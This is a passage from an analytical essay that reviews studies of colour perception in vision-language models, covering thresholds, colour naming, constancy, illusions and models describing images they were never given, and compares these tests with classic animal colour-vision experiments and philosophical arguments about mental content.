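Brightness is less of a problem here than in the tests on seals, because the three numbers for each pixel already contain information about colour. But there are still at least three ways a model can give the right answer without representing the colour of the thing in the picture.

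| Rival explanation | Example | How to exclude it | Nearest rival in animal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the pixel value | A table that converts (0, 0, 255) into "blue" | Change the lighting, so that the pixels change but the surface doesn't | A bee that remembers the light a card reflected, not the card |
| Recalling an object's usual colour | Answering "yellow" for any banana | Show plain patches, or objects in unusual colours | A bee that remembers where the food was |
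| Repeating text about the stimulus | Answering "they are the same grey" for a famous illusion | Alter the picture so that the text is no longer true of it | None, since animals don't read about their tests |

### Colour thresholds inside the encoder

Discrimination is the least demanding test. The smallest colour difference that people can detect depends on the starting colour and the direction of the change. If we start from one blue and mark how far we can move towards green, red or yellow before a person notices, the marks form a rough ellipse. The person can't tell the colours inside it from the blue at its centre. MacAdam mapped such discrimination ellipses in 1942.

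Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, looked for similar regions in 50 vision encoders, the networks that convert an image into lists of numbers. They used 18 reference colours at four levels of saturation and kept lightness constant, which removed the brightness cue. Around each reference colour they sampled 250 colours inside the human ellipse and 250 outside it. They gave each colour to the encoder as a plain patch, then picked the 250 colours whose lists of numbers were most similar to the reference colour's. If $G$ is the set of colours inside the ellipse and $P$ is the set they picked, the overlap score is

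$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G \cup P|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

The best encoder, AIM-v2, scored only about 0.22. It was trained on text as well as images, but several other encoders trained with text were among the worst. Encoders trained on images alone, without labels or captions, generally did better than the rest. VGG16, an older network, did about as well as much larger recent ones.

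A score of 0.22 means that about 90 of the 250 colours picked were inside the ellipse. Picking at random would put 125 inside, for a score of 0.33, and an encoder that represented nearby colours as more alike should score even higher. The procedure therefore probably differed from the description, so the scores are weak evidence of how far the encoders are from people. Picking exactly 250 colours also fixes the size of the encoder's region in advance, so the score can't show how small a difference the encoder registers.

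The study also measured distances inside the encoder rather than the model's answers. An encoder may produce different numbers for two blues while the language model that uses those numbers calls both "blue". Lettvin's recordings from the frog's optic nerve had the same limitation, whereas von Helversen measured bees' thresholds from their choices.

### Names for plain patches

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed six fairly small models plain patches of colour and asked them to name each colour. A plain patch contains no object, so a model can't answer by recalling an object's usual colour.

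The researchers began with 330 colour chips from classic studies of human naming. On the 111 most typical chips, the vision-language models agreed with people 83 to 100 per cent of the time. Agreement on all 330 chips was lower, at 64 to 83 per cent, but this was measured against two mathematical models of human naming rather than people's own answers.

They then asked each model to name each of 957 colours freely, 100 times. All the models used the same 21 terms, including "green", "teal" and "beige", which made up about two thirds of the answers. Some models rarely used any others. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 also used "light blue" and "dark blue".

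GLM4.1V's answers don't show that it can't tell those blues apart, just as bees' visits to both blue and violet don't show that they can't tell those colours apart. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four versions of InternVL that had the same type of vision encoder but language models of different sizes. The 21 common terms made up 73 per cent of answers from the smallest version, 60 per cent from a larger one and 79 per cent from the largest. "Brown" made up 10 per cent of answers from the smallest version but only 3 per cent from that larger version. The name a model gives a colour therefore depends on which words its language model tends to use, as well as on how the encoder represents the colour.

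These tests don't rule out that a model is only reading pixel values. A short program could do well on every patch by dividing the possible pixel values into regions and giving each a colour name.

The researchers also rendered objects such as mugs, sofas and teddy bears, along with plain geometric shapes, in all 957 colours. InternVL3 used a modifier such as "light" or "dark" in about 54 per cent of its answers for sofas but only 6.4 per cent for cubes. So the object affected how specific the colour name was, but this doesn't show that the model replaced the colour in the picture with the object's usual one, since sofas have no usual colour. An object that does have one, such as a banana rendered in blue, would test this more directly.

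### Colours that belong partly to a category

People's colour categories have soft boundaries, so a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) tested whether encoders reflect this. They compared 11 encoders with COLIBRI, a mathematical model fitted to a survey of 2,496 people, which gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories. They showed the encoders the 330 chips as plain patches and as shaded spheres. For each encoder, they correlated the similarities between its outputs for different chips with the similarities between those chips in COLIBRI.

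Colours that are close together usually belong to the same categories, so an encoder could agree with COLIBRI just by registering how far apart colours are. (The errors of Garside's monkeys raised a similar doubt about categories.) Igali and Shamoi therefore calculated a partial correlation,

$$p = \frac{\rho_{mf} - \rho_{ml}\,\rho_{fl}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ml}^2)(1-\rho_{fl}^2)}},$$

where $m$ stands for the encoder, $f$ for COLIBRI and $l$ for a standard formula for colour difference. If the encoder agreed with COLIBRI only because both follow colour difference, the top of the fraction would be zero.

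The two best encoders were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of pictures. On the shaded spheres, the better one correlated with COLIBRI at 0.67 before the correction and 0.47 after it. No other encoder exceeded 0.58 before the correction or 0.28 after it. OpenCLIP, which learned from captioned images, fell from 0.44 to about zero with the correction.

The correction rules out the simplest kind of pixel reading, in which similarity just follows colour difference, but the encoder could still be calculating something more complicated from the pixels. Masked autoencoders also learn without captions, so their agreement with COLIBRI can't come from text about colours.

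However, which encoder best matches people depends on the human ability tested. AIM-v2 came first on thresholds and the masked autoencoders on graded categories. Ehab and colleagues also cite Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who compared 16 networks with people's similarity judgements for 93 colours and found that only CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, agreed in detail. Saying that an encoder "represents colour as people do" is therefore too vague without naming the human ability it resembles.

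Igali and Shamoi also used photographs, and trained simple classifiers to identify the colours of the main object and the background from each encoder's output. With encoders trained on captions, the classifiers were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the object than for the background. With masked autoencoders, the gap was 2 points or less.

The larger gap may arise because the encoders trained on captions are good at recognising objects. If an encoder's output indicates that the picture shows a banana, a classifier can learn to predict yellow from that alone. The gap therefore does not by itself show that these encoders attach colours to objects, as Skorupski and Chittka require of colour vision. To rule out the object-recognition explanation, the researchers would need photographs of objects in unusual colours.

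### The nonsense-word baseline

CLIP models convert both words and images into lists of numbers, so researchers can measure directly which colour best fits a word. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) tested 162 models on the 480 coloured squares of a board game. For each of 100 words, such as "banana" and "rage", they found the square that each model matched most closely. They also collected choices from 325 people and left out nine who reported colour blindness.

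A choice counted as a failure if it fell outside the region expected to contain about 95 per cent of people's choices. For minerals, the MobileCLIP models failed 3.6 per cent of the time, while individual people, each compared with everyone else, failed 15 per cent of the time. A model can fail less often than people by always choosing a colour near the middle of people's answers. For popular culture, the multilingual models failed 41 per cent of the time and people failed 20 per cent of the time.

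This test can't rule out recall of an object's usual colour, because the task requires it. The models receive the word "banana" and coloured squares, but no image of a banana whose colour they could judge.

The study's most useful contribution is a control. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also gave the models 16 inputs that have no colour: numbers, common words such as "the", invented words such as "Glimborp" and random strings of characters. A model's choice for "Glimborp" shows which colour it falls back on when it has nothing to go on. By the researchers' final count, 44 of the 162 models tended to choose the same strong colour for different kinds of nonsense. Another 45 tended to choose one particular square, I18, and the remaining 73 had no consistent default. (The article also gives a different breakdown, with a fourth group of models that have a default for only some kinds of nonsense.)

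I18 was also the models' most frequent choice for "apple", "toad" and "rage". The researchers describe this as a bias towards blue, because the square lies in the blue part of the board. But it is also the greyest square, so many of these models may have defaulted to a near-grey.

Under either description, the default can make a model look more successful than it is. People choose blue for "winter", so when a model that picks I18 whenever it is uncertain is given that word, its answer seems to match theirs. Hess raised the same kind of objection to von Frisch, pointing out that bees trained on grey also visited blue paper. In both cases, the experimenter needs to test what the animal or model chooses when it has been given no reason to choose any colour.

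### The same surface in a different light

A model cannot pass a constancy test by reading pixel values, because the pixels change while the correct answer stays the same. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 models on about 250 problems, most of them based on photographs or videos. Average accuracy was 59 per cent for colour, 58 per cent for size and 72 per cent for shape. The best models, including GPT-4o, scored above 90 per cent overall. A model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about 10 percentage points higher on colour, but parameter count explained only about a tenth of the variation between models.

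Sun, Wang and colleagues ask whether vision-language models have "functional" constancy, in which their representation of a surface really stays stable, or only "correlational" constancy, which comes from having seen many pictures. For example, a model that calls a wall white in orange light may have corrected for the light, or it may have learned that most walls are white. Tests with familiar objects therefore rule out one alternative explanation but not another, that the model is recalling the object's usual colour.

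Werner's experiment with bees excluded both, because her filters had no usual colour and her matching plate gave off the light the bees had learned. An equivalent test for models would use unfamiliar objects and include a wrong answer whose pixels match those of the original.

Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *APPCON-BENCH*, met the first of these conditions, although they tested gloss and metallic appearance instead of colour. They rendered blobs and bumpy spheres in 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. In the simplest task, a person or model saw a reference object and two candidates, and chose the candidate made of the same material as the reference. The candidates matched each other in shape and lighting, but differed from the reference in one of the two. Other versions of the task added further images as context, or a third candidate. They tested 420 people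 and 12 models, and Qwen3.8-27B did best of the models on these tasks.

| Task | What changed | People correct | Qwen3.8-27B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates | Lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Two candidates | Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Two candidates, with context | Lighting | 74.4% | 76.8% |
| Two candidates, with context | Shape | 80.1% | 72.3% |
| Three candidates, with context | Lighting | 62.1% | 63.1% |
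| Three candidates, with context | Shape | 65.3% | 55.8% |

Qwen3.8 was slightly better than people when the lighting changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. Older models did much worse, and LLaVA-1.6 was no better than chance at choosing between two candidates.

The objects were unfamiliar and the images new, so neither recall nor text about the stimulus can explain Qwen3.8's success. However, Chittka's warning about constancy tests on insects applies here too. The correct candidate may simply have looked more like the reference object, even in the new light. The test included no deliberate counterpart to Werner's matching plate, so it doesn't rule this out.

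Another task showed two objects and asked whether they were made of the same material, which looked glossier and which looked more metallic. When the materials differed and Qwen3.8 reported differences in both gloss and metallic appearance, it still said the materials were the same in 39.5 per cent of cases. People did so in 14 per cent. In general, Qwen3.8 was more inclined than people to answer "same", which would raise its score when the materials matched. This bias can't explain its success when it was given two candidates, because it had to choose one of them.

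People are also poor at ignoring the lighting, and reported a difference in gloss in 62.8 per cent of pairs in which only the lighting had changed. Qwen3.8 and people largely agreed on which kinds of lighting made objects look glossier. These shared errors are better evidence of similar processing than equal scores would be, because accuracy can explain why two systems give the same correct answers but not why they make the same mistakes.

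### Pictures altered to remove the illusion

Visual illusions are a well-known source of such errors. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. But the famous illusions appear with explanations in many books and web pages, so a model's answer that one line looks longer may come from recognising the picture and repeating what people have written about it.

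In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten famous figures to remove the illusion from each, as a control. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, one line really is much longer than the other. Three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, recognised the original illusions but also treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the altered pictures that way. They even reported illusions in some of the simple drawings he had included to check that the models could see lines and shapes at all.

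The problem persisted in later models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, altered 27 illusions by varying amounts and made matching pictures without the misleading surroundings. They asked each question in two opposite forms, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they differed in length, and gave credit only if the model answered both correctly. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored as follows.

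| Picture | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| With the illusion's surroundings | 91.7% | 4.5% |
| Without them | 96.6% | 52.2% |

The breakdown of GPT-5's results on the illusions shows that it usually answered as if it had been given the original picture. Its average of 48 per cent is misleading because it looks like guessing. Nick the seal's overall score was misleading in the same way.

GPT-5 also failed on almost half of the altered pictures that had no misleading surroundings, so memory doesn't explain all of its mistakes. Its score fell by 87.3 points with the misleading surroundings and by 44.3 points without them. Sun, Li and colleagues take the ratio of these declines, 1.97, as a sign that memory overrides what is in the picture. The ratio was below 1 for every Qwen model they tested, and they attribute those failures mainly to weak vision. Claude Opus 4.1 was in between, and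 its accuracy depended on how strongly they had altered the picture.

### New drawings of old illusions

Newer models do better on a stricter test. Watanabe (2026) made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions for *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. Each illusion had an ordinary version, a version with the misleading surroundings reversed and a control without them. He tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended reasoning and with the minimum the settings allowed.

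When asked which line was actually longer, or which grey was lighter, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Haiku did so 3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 13 per cent without. When asked which looked longer or lighter, both models often gave the illusory answer, even if they had just been told in the question that the two were the same.

Watanabe's wording may have encouraged the models to name one side. He therefore took only the answers that did so, and calculated the share that agreed with the illusion:

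$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion}}}{n_{\text{illusion}} + n_{\text{other}}}.$$

Reversing the surroundings reverses the illusion, so a model that always picks the left side, or always gives the same answer, gets a $D$ of 0.5. With reasoning, Sonnet averaged 0.81 on a neutral question and 0.85 after being told the truth. The table gives $D$ on the neutral question for colour and lightness illusions.

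| Illusion | Haiku, little reasoning | Haiku, reasoning | Sonnet, little reasoning | Sonnet, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour contrast | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simultaneous lightness contrast | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Checker shadow | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| White's effect | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

In the colour contrast illusion, two patches of the same colour look different to people because of the colours around them. Reading pixel values can't explain Sonnet's answers, because a program that compared the pixels of the two patches would answer "same". A memorised answer to one famous picture can't explain them either, because Sonnet's answers flipped when Watanabe reversed the surroundings. With little reasoning, Haiku also used the surroundings, but in the opposite direction from people.

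Other answers did come from recognising the figure. For four illusions, both models reported a spiral, a triangle or movement in 90 to 100 per cent of the control drawings, which shouldn't produce the effect in people. Haiku did much the same with a fifth figure, the "rotating snakes", a still pattern that seems to turn. Sonnet also reported rotation in the control version of the snakes, but when it used reasoning and the illusion was present, it nearly always gave the direction people should see.

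Even in colour contrast tests, a model may be repeating a general claim from text, such as that a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background, rather than text about the specific stimulus. It would then need to identify the darker background, but not to represent the patch on it as lighter. Watanabe accepts that his results can't distinguish a human-like illusion from knowledge of how people describe illusions. This problem doesn't arise for bees that make the same mistake, because they can't learn from descriptions.

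The wording of the question makes the second explanation more plausible. A person who sees the Müller-Lyer figure for the first time also gets the physical question wrong, because the lines look unequal, but Sonnet almost never did. It may have compared the lines accurately and then, when asked how they looked, added what people usually say.

A further experiment could help to decide between the two. Watanabe included real differences of 10 per cent only in drawings without the misleading surroundings. He could add small real differences to the illusions themselves and ask which line is actually longer. A model with a human-like illusion should miss differences that work against the illusion and detect equally small ones that work with it. A model that has only learned how people describe the figure should do equally well with both, unless it recognises the figure and answers "same" without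 comparing the lines. He would also need results from people on the same drawings, which he has not collected, and from models made by companies other than Anthropic.

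## Image descriptions given when there is no image

If Sonnet answered the illusion questions from what people have written about illusions, it might have given some of the same answers without the drawings. An experimenter can check for this by asking the question without the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models this way, and the models often described the missing picture in detail.

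### Scoring a mirage

Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions about images without including the images or mentioning that they were missing. There were ten questions in each of 20 categories, which included chest X-rays, birds, paintings and number plates. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

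Asadi and colleagues call such a reply a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination, in which, for example, a model describes details that are not in an image it was given. If a user attaches a photograph of a blue card and the model calls the card green, anyone can find the error by looking at the photograph. If the user forgets to attach the photograph and the model writes "the card in the image is blue", the sentence is a mirage even if the card on the user's desk happens to be blue, because there is no image to check it against.

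GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate was the percentage of replies that did neither, regardless of whether the answer was right. This rule is broader than the definition of a mirage, because it also counts confident replies that describe nothing visual.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Models produced mirages less often in the companies' chat applications than when the researchers accessed them directly through software, but adding a line stating that the message had one attachment raised the rates in the applications to similar levels. A question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is an X-ray, so the mirage rate partly measures how readily a model accepts a false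 assumption.

### Passing a vision test without the images

Developers measure how well models understand images with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated a "mirage score" for each combination:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

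The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks near the top.

These percentages include answers that a model could get right by guessing. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with images and 60 per cent without them on questions with four answer options. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75 per cent. But guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model is 55 points above chance with images and 35 points above chance without them. It therefore keeps 35/55, or 64 per cent, of its above-chance performance when the images are removed. In both calculations, removing the images lowers the score by 20 points.

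The correction matters more when there are fewer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so guessing scores 50 per cent. A model that learned nothing from the text and scored 80 per cent with the scans would still have a mirage score of about 63 per cent. Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding images. This is almost inevitable on a yes-or-no benchmark, because images can add at most 50 points to the 50 per cent a model gets by guessing.

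Guessing can't explain another of their results. They trained a text-only model with three billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it hadn't been trained on, the model outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the human-written ones.

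The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, who hadn't studied 100,000 questions from the same source. It shows that many of the answers can be worked out from the wording of the questions and answer options, not that the small model is good at reading X-rays. The model's explanations matter more to the question of perceptual content. The model could not take in images, so none of its descriptions of X-rays could report something it had perceived.

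### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that can be answered without the image, developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, and its accuracy was lower on all three than when they left out the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, telling the model to guess lowered its accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five.

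Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model works differently when it proceeds as if it had an image, and can then use patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. This is possible, but the instruction also asked the model to answer from its knowledge and to give a reason for its choice, and either request could have changed its accuracy. A better control would change only the statement about whether there was an image between conditions.

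Even if Asadi and colleagues are right, the result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 formed something like a mental picture. Describing an imaginary slide may help a model because the description resembles the text that usually accompanies the correct answer.

### Questions that no model could answer without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose "cleaning" a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent on the full set.

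Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, object that this method also removes questions that a model got right by luck. They tested five models on multiple-choice questions without the images, and for 61 per cent of the questions at least one model answered correctly. If all five had guessed independently, at least one would have been right on about 70 per cent. A question's removal is therefore poor evidence that its text gives away the answer.

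The cleaning also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero, because only questions it had got wrong remain. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the microscope questions, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. It may often have repeated its earlier wrong answers, or the remaining images may be difficult to interpret.

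The results on the cleaned MMMU-Pro set are more favourable to the models. None of the three models had answered any of its 428 questions correctly without the images. With the images, they answered 67 to 73 per cent correctly. Guessing again among four options would give about 25 per cent, so the images must have supplied much of the information the models needed.

### Replacing the image

A fluent description is weak evidence that a model received an image. Suppose a model always gives a confident description when it has an image and does so 60 per cent of the time when it has none. A confident description is then about 1.7 times as likely with an image as without one. Correct details are better evidence if the model could not have guessed them from the text, such as the characters on a number plate. The best evidence is that the details change when the experimenter changes the picture.

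Removing the image is the simplest change, but it lets a model notice that something is missing. A stricter control replaces the image with another of the same kind. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions paired with the right image, a different image of the same kind, an image from another field or a plain black image.

They report mirage rates of 57.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, two models released after Asadi and colleagues' tests. These are shares of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image, so the highest possible rate was 75 per cent. Among inputs with a wrong or black image, the rates were 76 and 97 per cent.

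Miah and colleagues then asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank when they answered. Claude Opus 4.8 now classified only 15 per cent of the wrong or black images as related to the question, and GPT-5.4 classified 24 per cent as related. Both models could therefore usually detect an unsuitable image, but seldom reported it unless asked. Some weaker models accepted most of the unsuitable images even when asked to classify them.

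Miah and colleagues' original rates are probably too high, because their judge checked only whether a reply expressed uncertainty. It counts a reply as a mirage even when the model received the wrong photograph and described it accurately. Ahmed and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, therefore also used a judge that received a caption of the image. People labelled 420 replies and agreed with about 48 per cent of the mirages reported by the uncertainty judge and 60 per cent of those reported by the caption judge. The overcount may be smaller in Asadi and colleagues' study, which used a different model as the judge and gave models no wrong images to describe.

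Ahmed and colleagues tested ten openly available models with wrong or black images and, using the judge with captions, found mirages in 45 to 88 per cent of replies. They then trained the models to decline questions paired with such images. The table gives the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image given with the question | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
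| Black | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another field | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Different image of the same kind | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Even before the training, the model produced far fewer mirages with an image from another field than with a black one, so the image influenced its replies. It had the most trouble learning to tell apart two images of the same kind, such as two chest X-rays.

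Other experiments change only part of the picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the thing a question asked about with something else, and six models still answered "yes" in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports a similar test with pictures edited so that an object lacks an essential part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly reported the part in 98.3 per cent of the original pictures, but was right about only 44.1 per cent of the edited ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores were 94.9 and 75.4 per cent.

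Editing a picture can leave visible traces, and a model may respond to these instead of to the missing object. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) controls for this by running pictures through the same editing software with an instruction to preserve the content. If these pictures also change a model's answers, the missing object can't be the whole explanation.

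### Inventing an image and using a real one

A model that describes images it never received may still use the ones it does receive. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models on ten sets of questions with and without images. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12 per cent without the image and 89 per cent with it. On a set of difficult medical questions, it was 41 per cent without the image and 43 per cent with it. The models therefore depended heavily on the image for the document questions and hardly at all for the medical ones. GPT-5.5 often returned an empty reply, so its results come from a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the questions.

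In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), researchers replaced the data a model had computed from one image with the data from another. The model's answers moved towards what the second image showed, provided that it hadn't yet put the relevant information into words. A swap unrelated to the question reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, so disruption alone doesn't explain the change in the answers.

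Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation of why a model might do both. Training rewards a model for predicting the correct answer $A$ from a question $Q$ and an image $V$. The most that it can gain by using the image is the amount by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer,

$$I(A;V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V),$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the question, the image can provide up to 1 bit of information. If the wording already makes "no" 95 per cent likely, it can provide only 0.29 bits. Training therefore gives a model little reason to use the image for questions with predictable answers. Ordinary training examples also always include the right image, so the model never learns to say that an image is missing.

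One of their control experiments supports the second part of this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further, only on questions paired with the correct images. Its accuracy with images rose from 49 to 56 per cent, while its mirage rate on wrong or black images rose from 45 to 96 per cent. The model may have gained accuracy by learning what answers usually look like rather than by using the images better.

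### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model could also ignore an image it is given and answer as if the image were missing, and its reply wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign of this in the internal states of two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

The researchers first asked a model each question with its image and again without it, then labelled the reply given with the image. They labelled it "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said without the image that it couldn't answer. They left out unclear cases, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

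A probe might succeed just by recognising the topic of a question. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not. This gave them pairs of replies about the same image and nearly the same question. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on only the words of the replies. The table shows the range of accuracy across three benchmarks after training on these pairs. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

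| What the classifier received | Ovis | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the reply | 58–67% | 45–59% |
| Internal numbers with the image | 65–75% | 57–72% |
| Change in the numbers when the image was added | 71–97% | 76–96% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the probe may partly have detected that the model had declined to answer. The label depends on what the model wrote without the image, and this probe received internal numbers from that condition. The probe in the middle row avoids this problem, but on some benchmarks it did only slightly better than the words alone. For Ovis on one set of medical questions, the figures were 68 per cent for the probe and 67 for the words alone.

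The labels are also uncertain. A model may give the same answer with and without an image because the text alone was enough to produce it and the image, when provided, confirmed it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are approximate and their results are only correlations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesise that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it constructs a "spurious image", an internal state like one that a real image would produce. The second kind would matter for perceptual content, because such a state could represent a card as blue when there was no card, much as some of the crows' nerve cells responded when there was no grey square. The main evidence is that the probes worked better on VQA-RAD, where the text of the questions contains few clues to the answers, than on the other two benchmarks, but this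 doesn't show that the models' states resembled those produced by real scans.

Researchers can also apply the missing-image control to a model's internal states. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports that altering the internal numbers that encode spatial information shifted two models' answers, by about 0.16 on the study's scale for one model and 0.17 for the other. With a blank canvas instead of an image, the effect was within 0.04 of zero. The test used only 20 examples of each question, but it is evidence that the effect depended on having a real image.

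## Whether a model's reports support the same inference

The blank canvas removed the effect in that last test, which suggests that the models' answers depended on a state produced by a real image. Biologists attributed colour vision to bees on evidence of much the same kind. A defender of language models might therefore argue as follows:

1. A pattern of responses to cards justifies attributing colour content to a bee.
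2. A model's responses about colour form a richer pattern, since it can name colours, compare them and explain its answers.
3. A richer pattern gives at least as much support as a simpler one.
4. So a model's responses justify attributing colour content to it.

Step 3 is doubtful. Von Frisch's bees did little more than land on a card, but this was good evidence of colour vision because he had arranged the cards so that a colour-blind bee would probably have landed elsewhere. Similarly, a page that a model writes about a blue card is good evidence of colour content only if a model without that content would have been unlikely to write it. Some philosophers still defend the conclusion in ways that don't depend on how much models write.

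### The case for content in models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, meet five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, help cause behaviour and take part in recognisable reasoning. The states should also have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and a selection process should have produced them. They argue that language models meet all five conditions, but leave open whether models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

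One example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5" and "D6", without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a further test in which researchers altered the activations to match a board with one square changed to a different colour. The model then chose moves that would have been legal on the altered board, so it was using the information that the probes had found.

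A model can therefore acquire states about something from text alone. But a list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, whereas general writing about colour doesn't determine the colour of the card on someone's desk. The evidence that a model's states mirror the structure of what they represent is also weaker for colour. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of colour concepts, but Abdou and colleagues found only a modest match.

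Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start instead from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks it for the capital of France. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so whatever justifies saying that the model answers also justifies attributing those states to it. Cappelen and Dever add that it is a fallacy to move from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". Michael Jordan, for example, is a basketball player but not just a basketball player. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make plenty of them.

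These are fair points against quick dismissals, but the argument doesn't show that the model perceives anything. A person who answers "blue" when asked about a card must believe something about the card, but may have got that belief from a label. So even if we grant that the model answers and has a belief about the card, we can't conclude that it sees the card.

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, defend a "behavioural inference principle", under which we should attribute consciousness to a system if doing so helps explain and predict its behaviour. Many researchers instead look for computations that are necessary according to theories of consciousness, and conclude that models lacking them are not conscious. Palminteri and Wu reply that scientists inferred those computations from human behaviour, and that both brains and large models are too complicated for anyone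 to identify their computations directly.

The principle is easy to apply to content, where it amounts to the same inference to the best explanation that biologists use for bees. But applying it doesn't mean taking fluent reports at face value. Palminteri and Wu think current language models are very likely not conscious, partly because these models can adopt any number of personas on command and start each conversation from scratch.

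### Reports learned from people who see

The main objection to the argument from bees is that a model trained to predict people's reports of what they saw will produce similar reports whether or not it has any perceptual state. Sighted people wrote much of the text that models learn from, and they wrote sentences such as "the sea looked green this morning" because of what they had seen. Bees also copy one another to some extent, but an experimenter can train them individually. Nobody can test a trained language model without the influence of its training text.

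A system trained on human behaviour can reproduce the signs of a mental state without having the state or intending to deceive anyone. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. Palminteri and Wu compare it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If researchers publish a list of the signs of colour vision, the list may end up in the next model's training data, along with examples of how people who see colours describe them.

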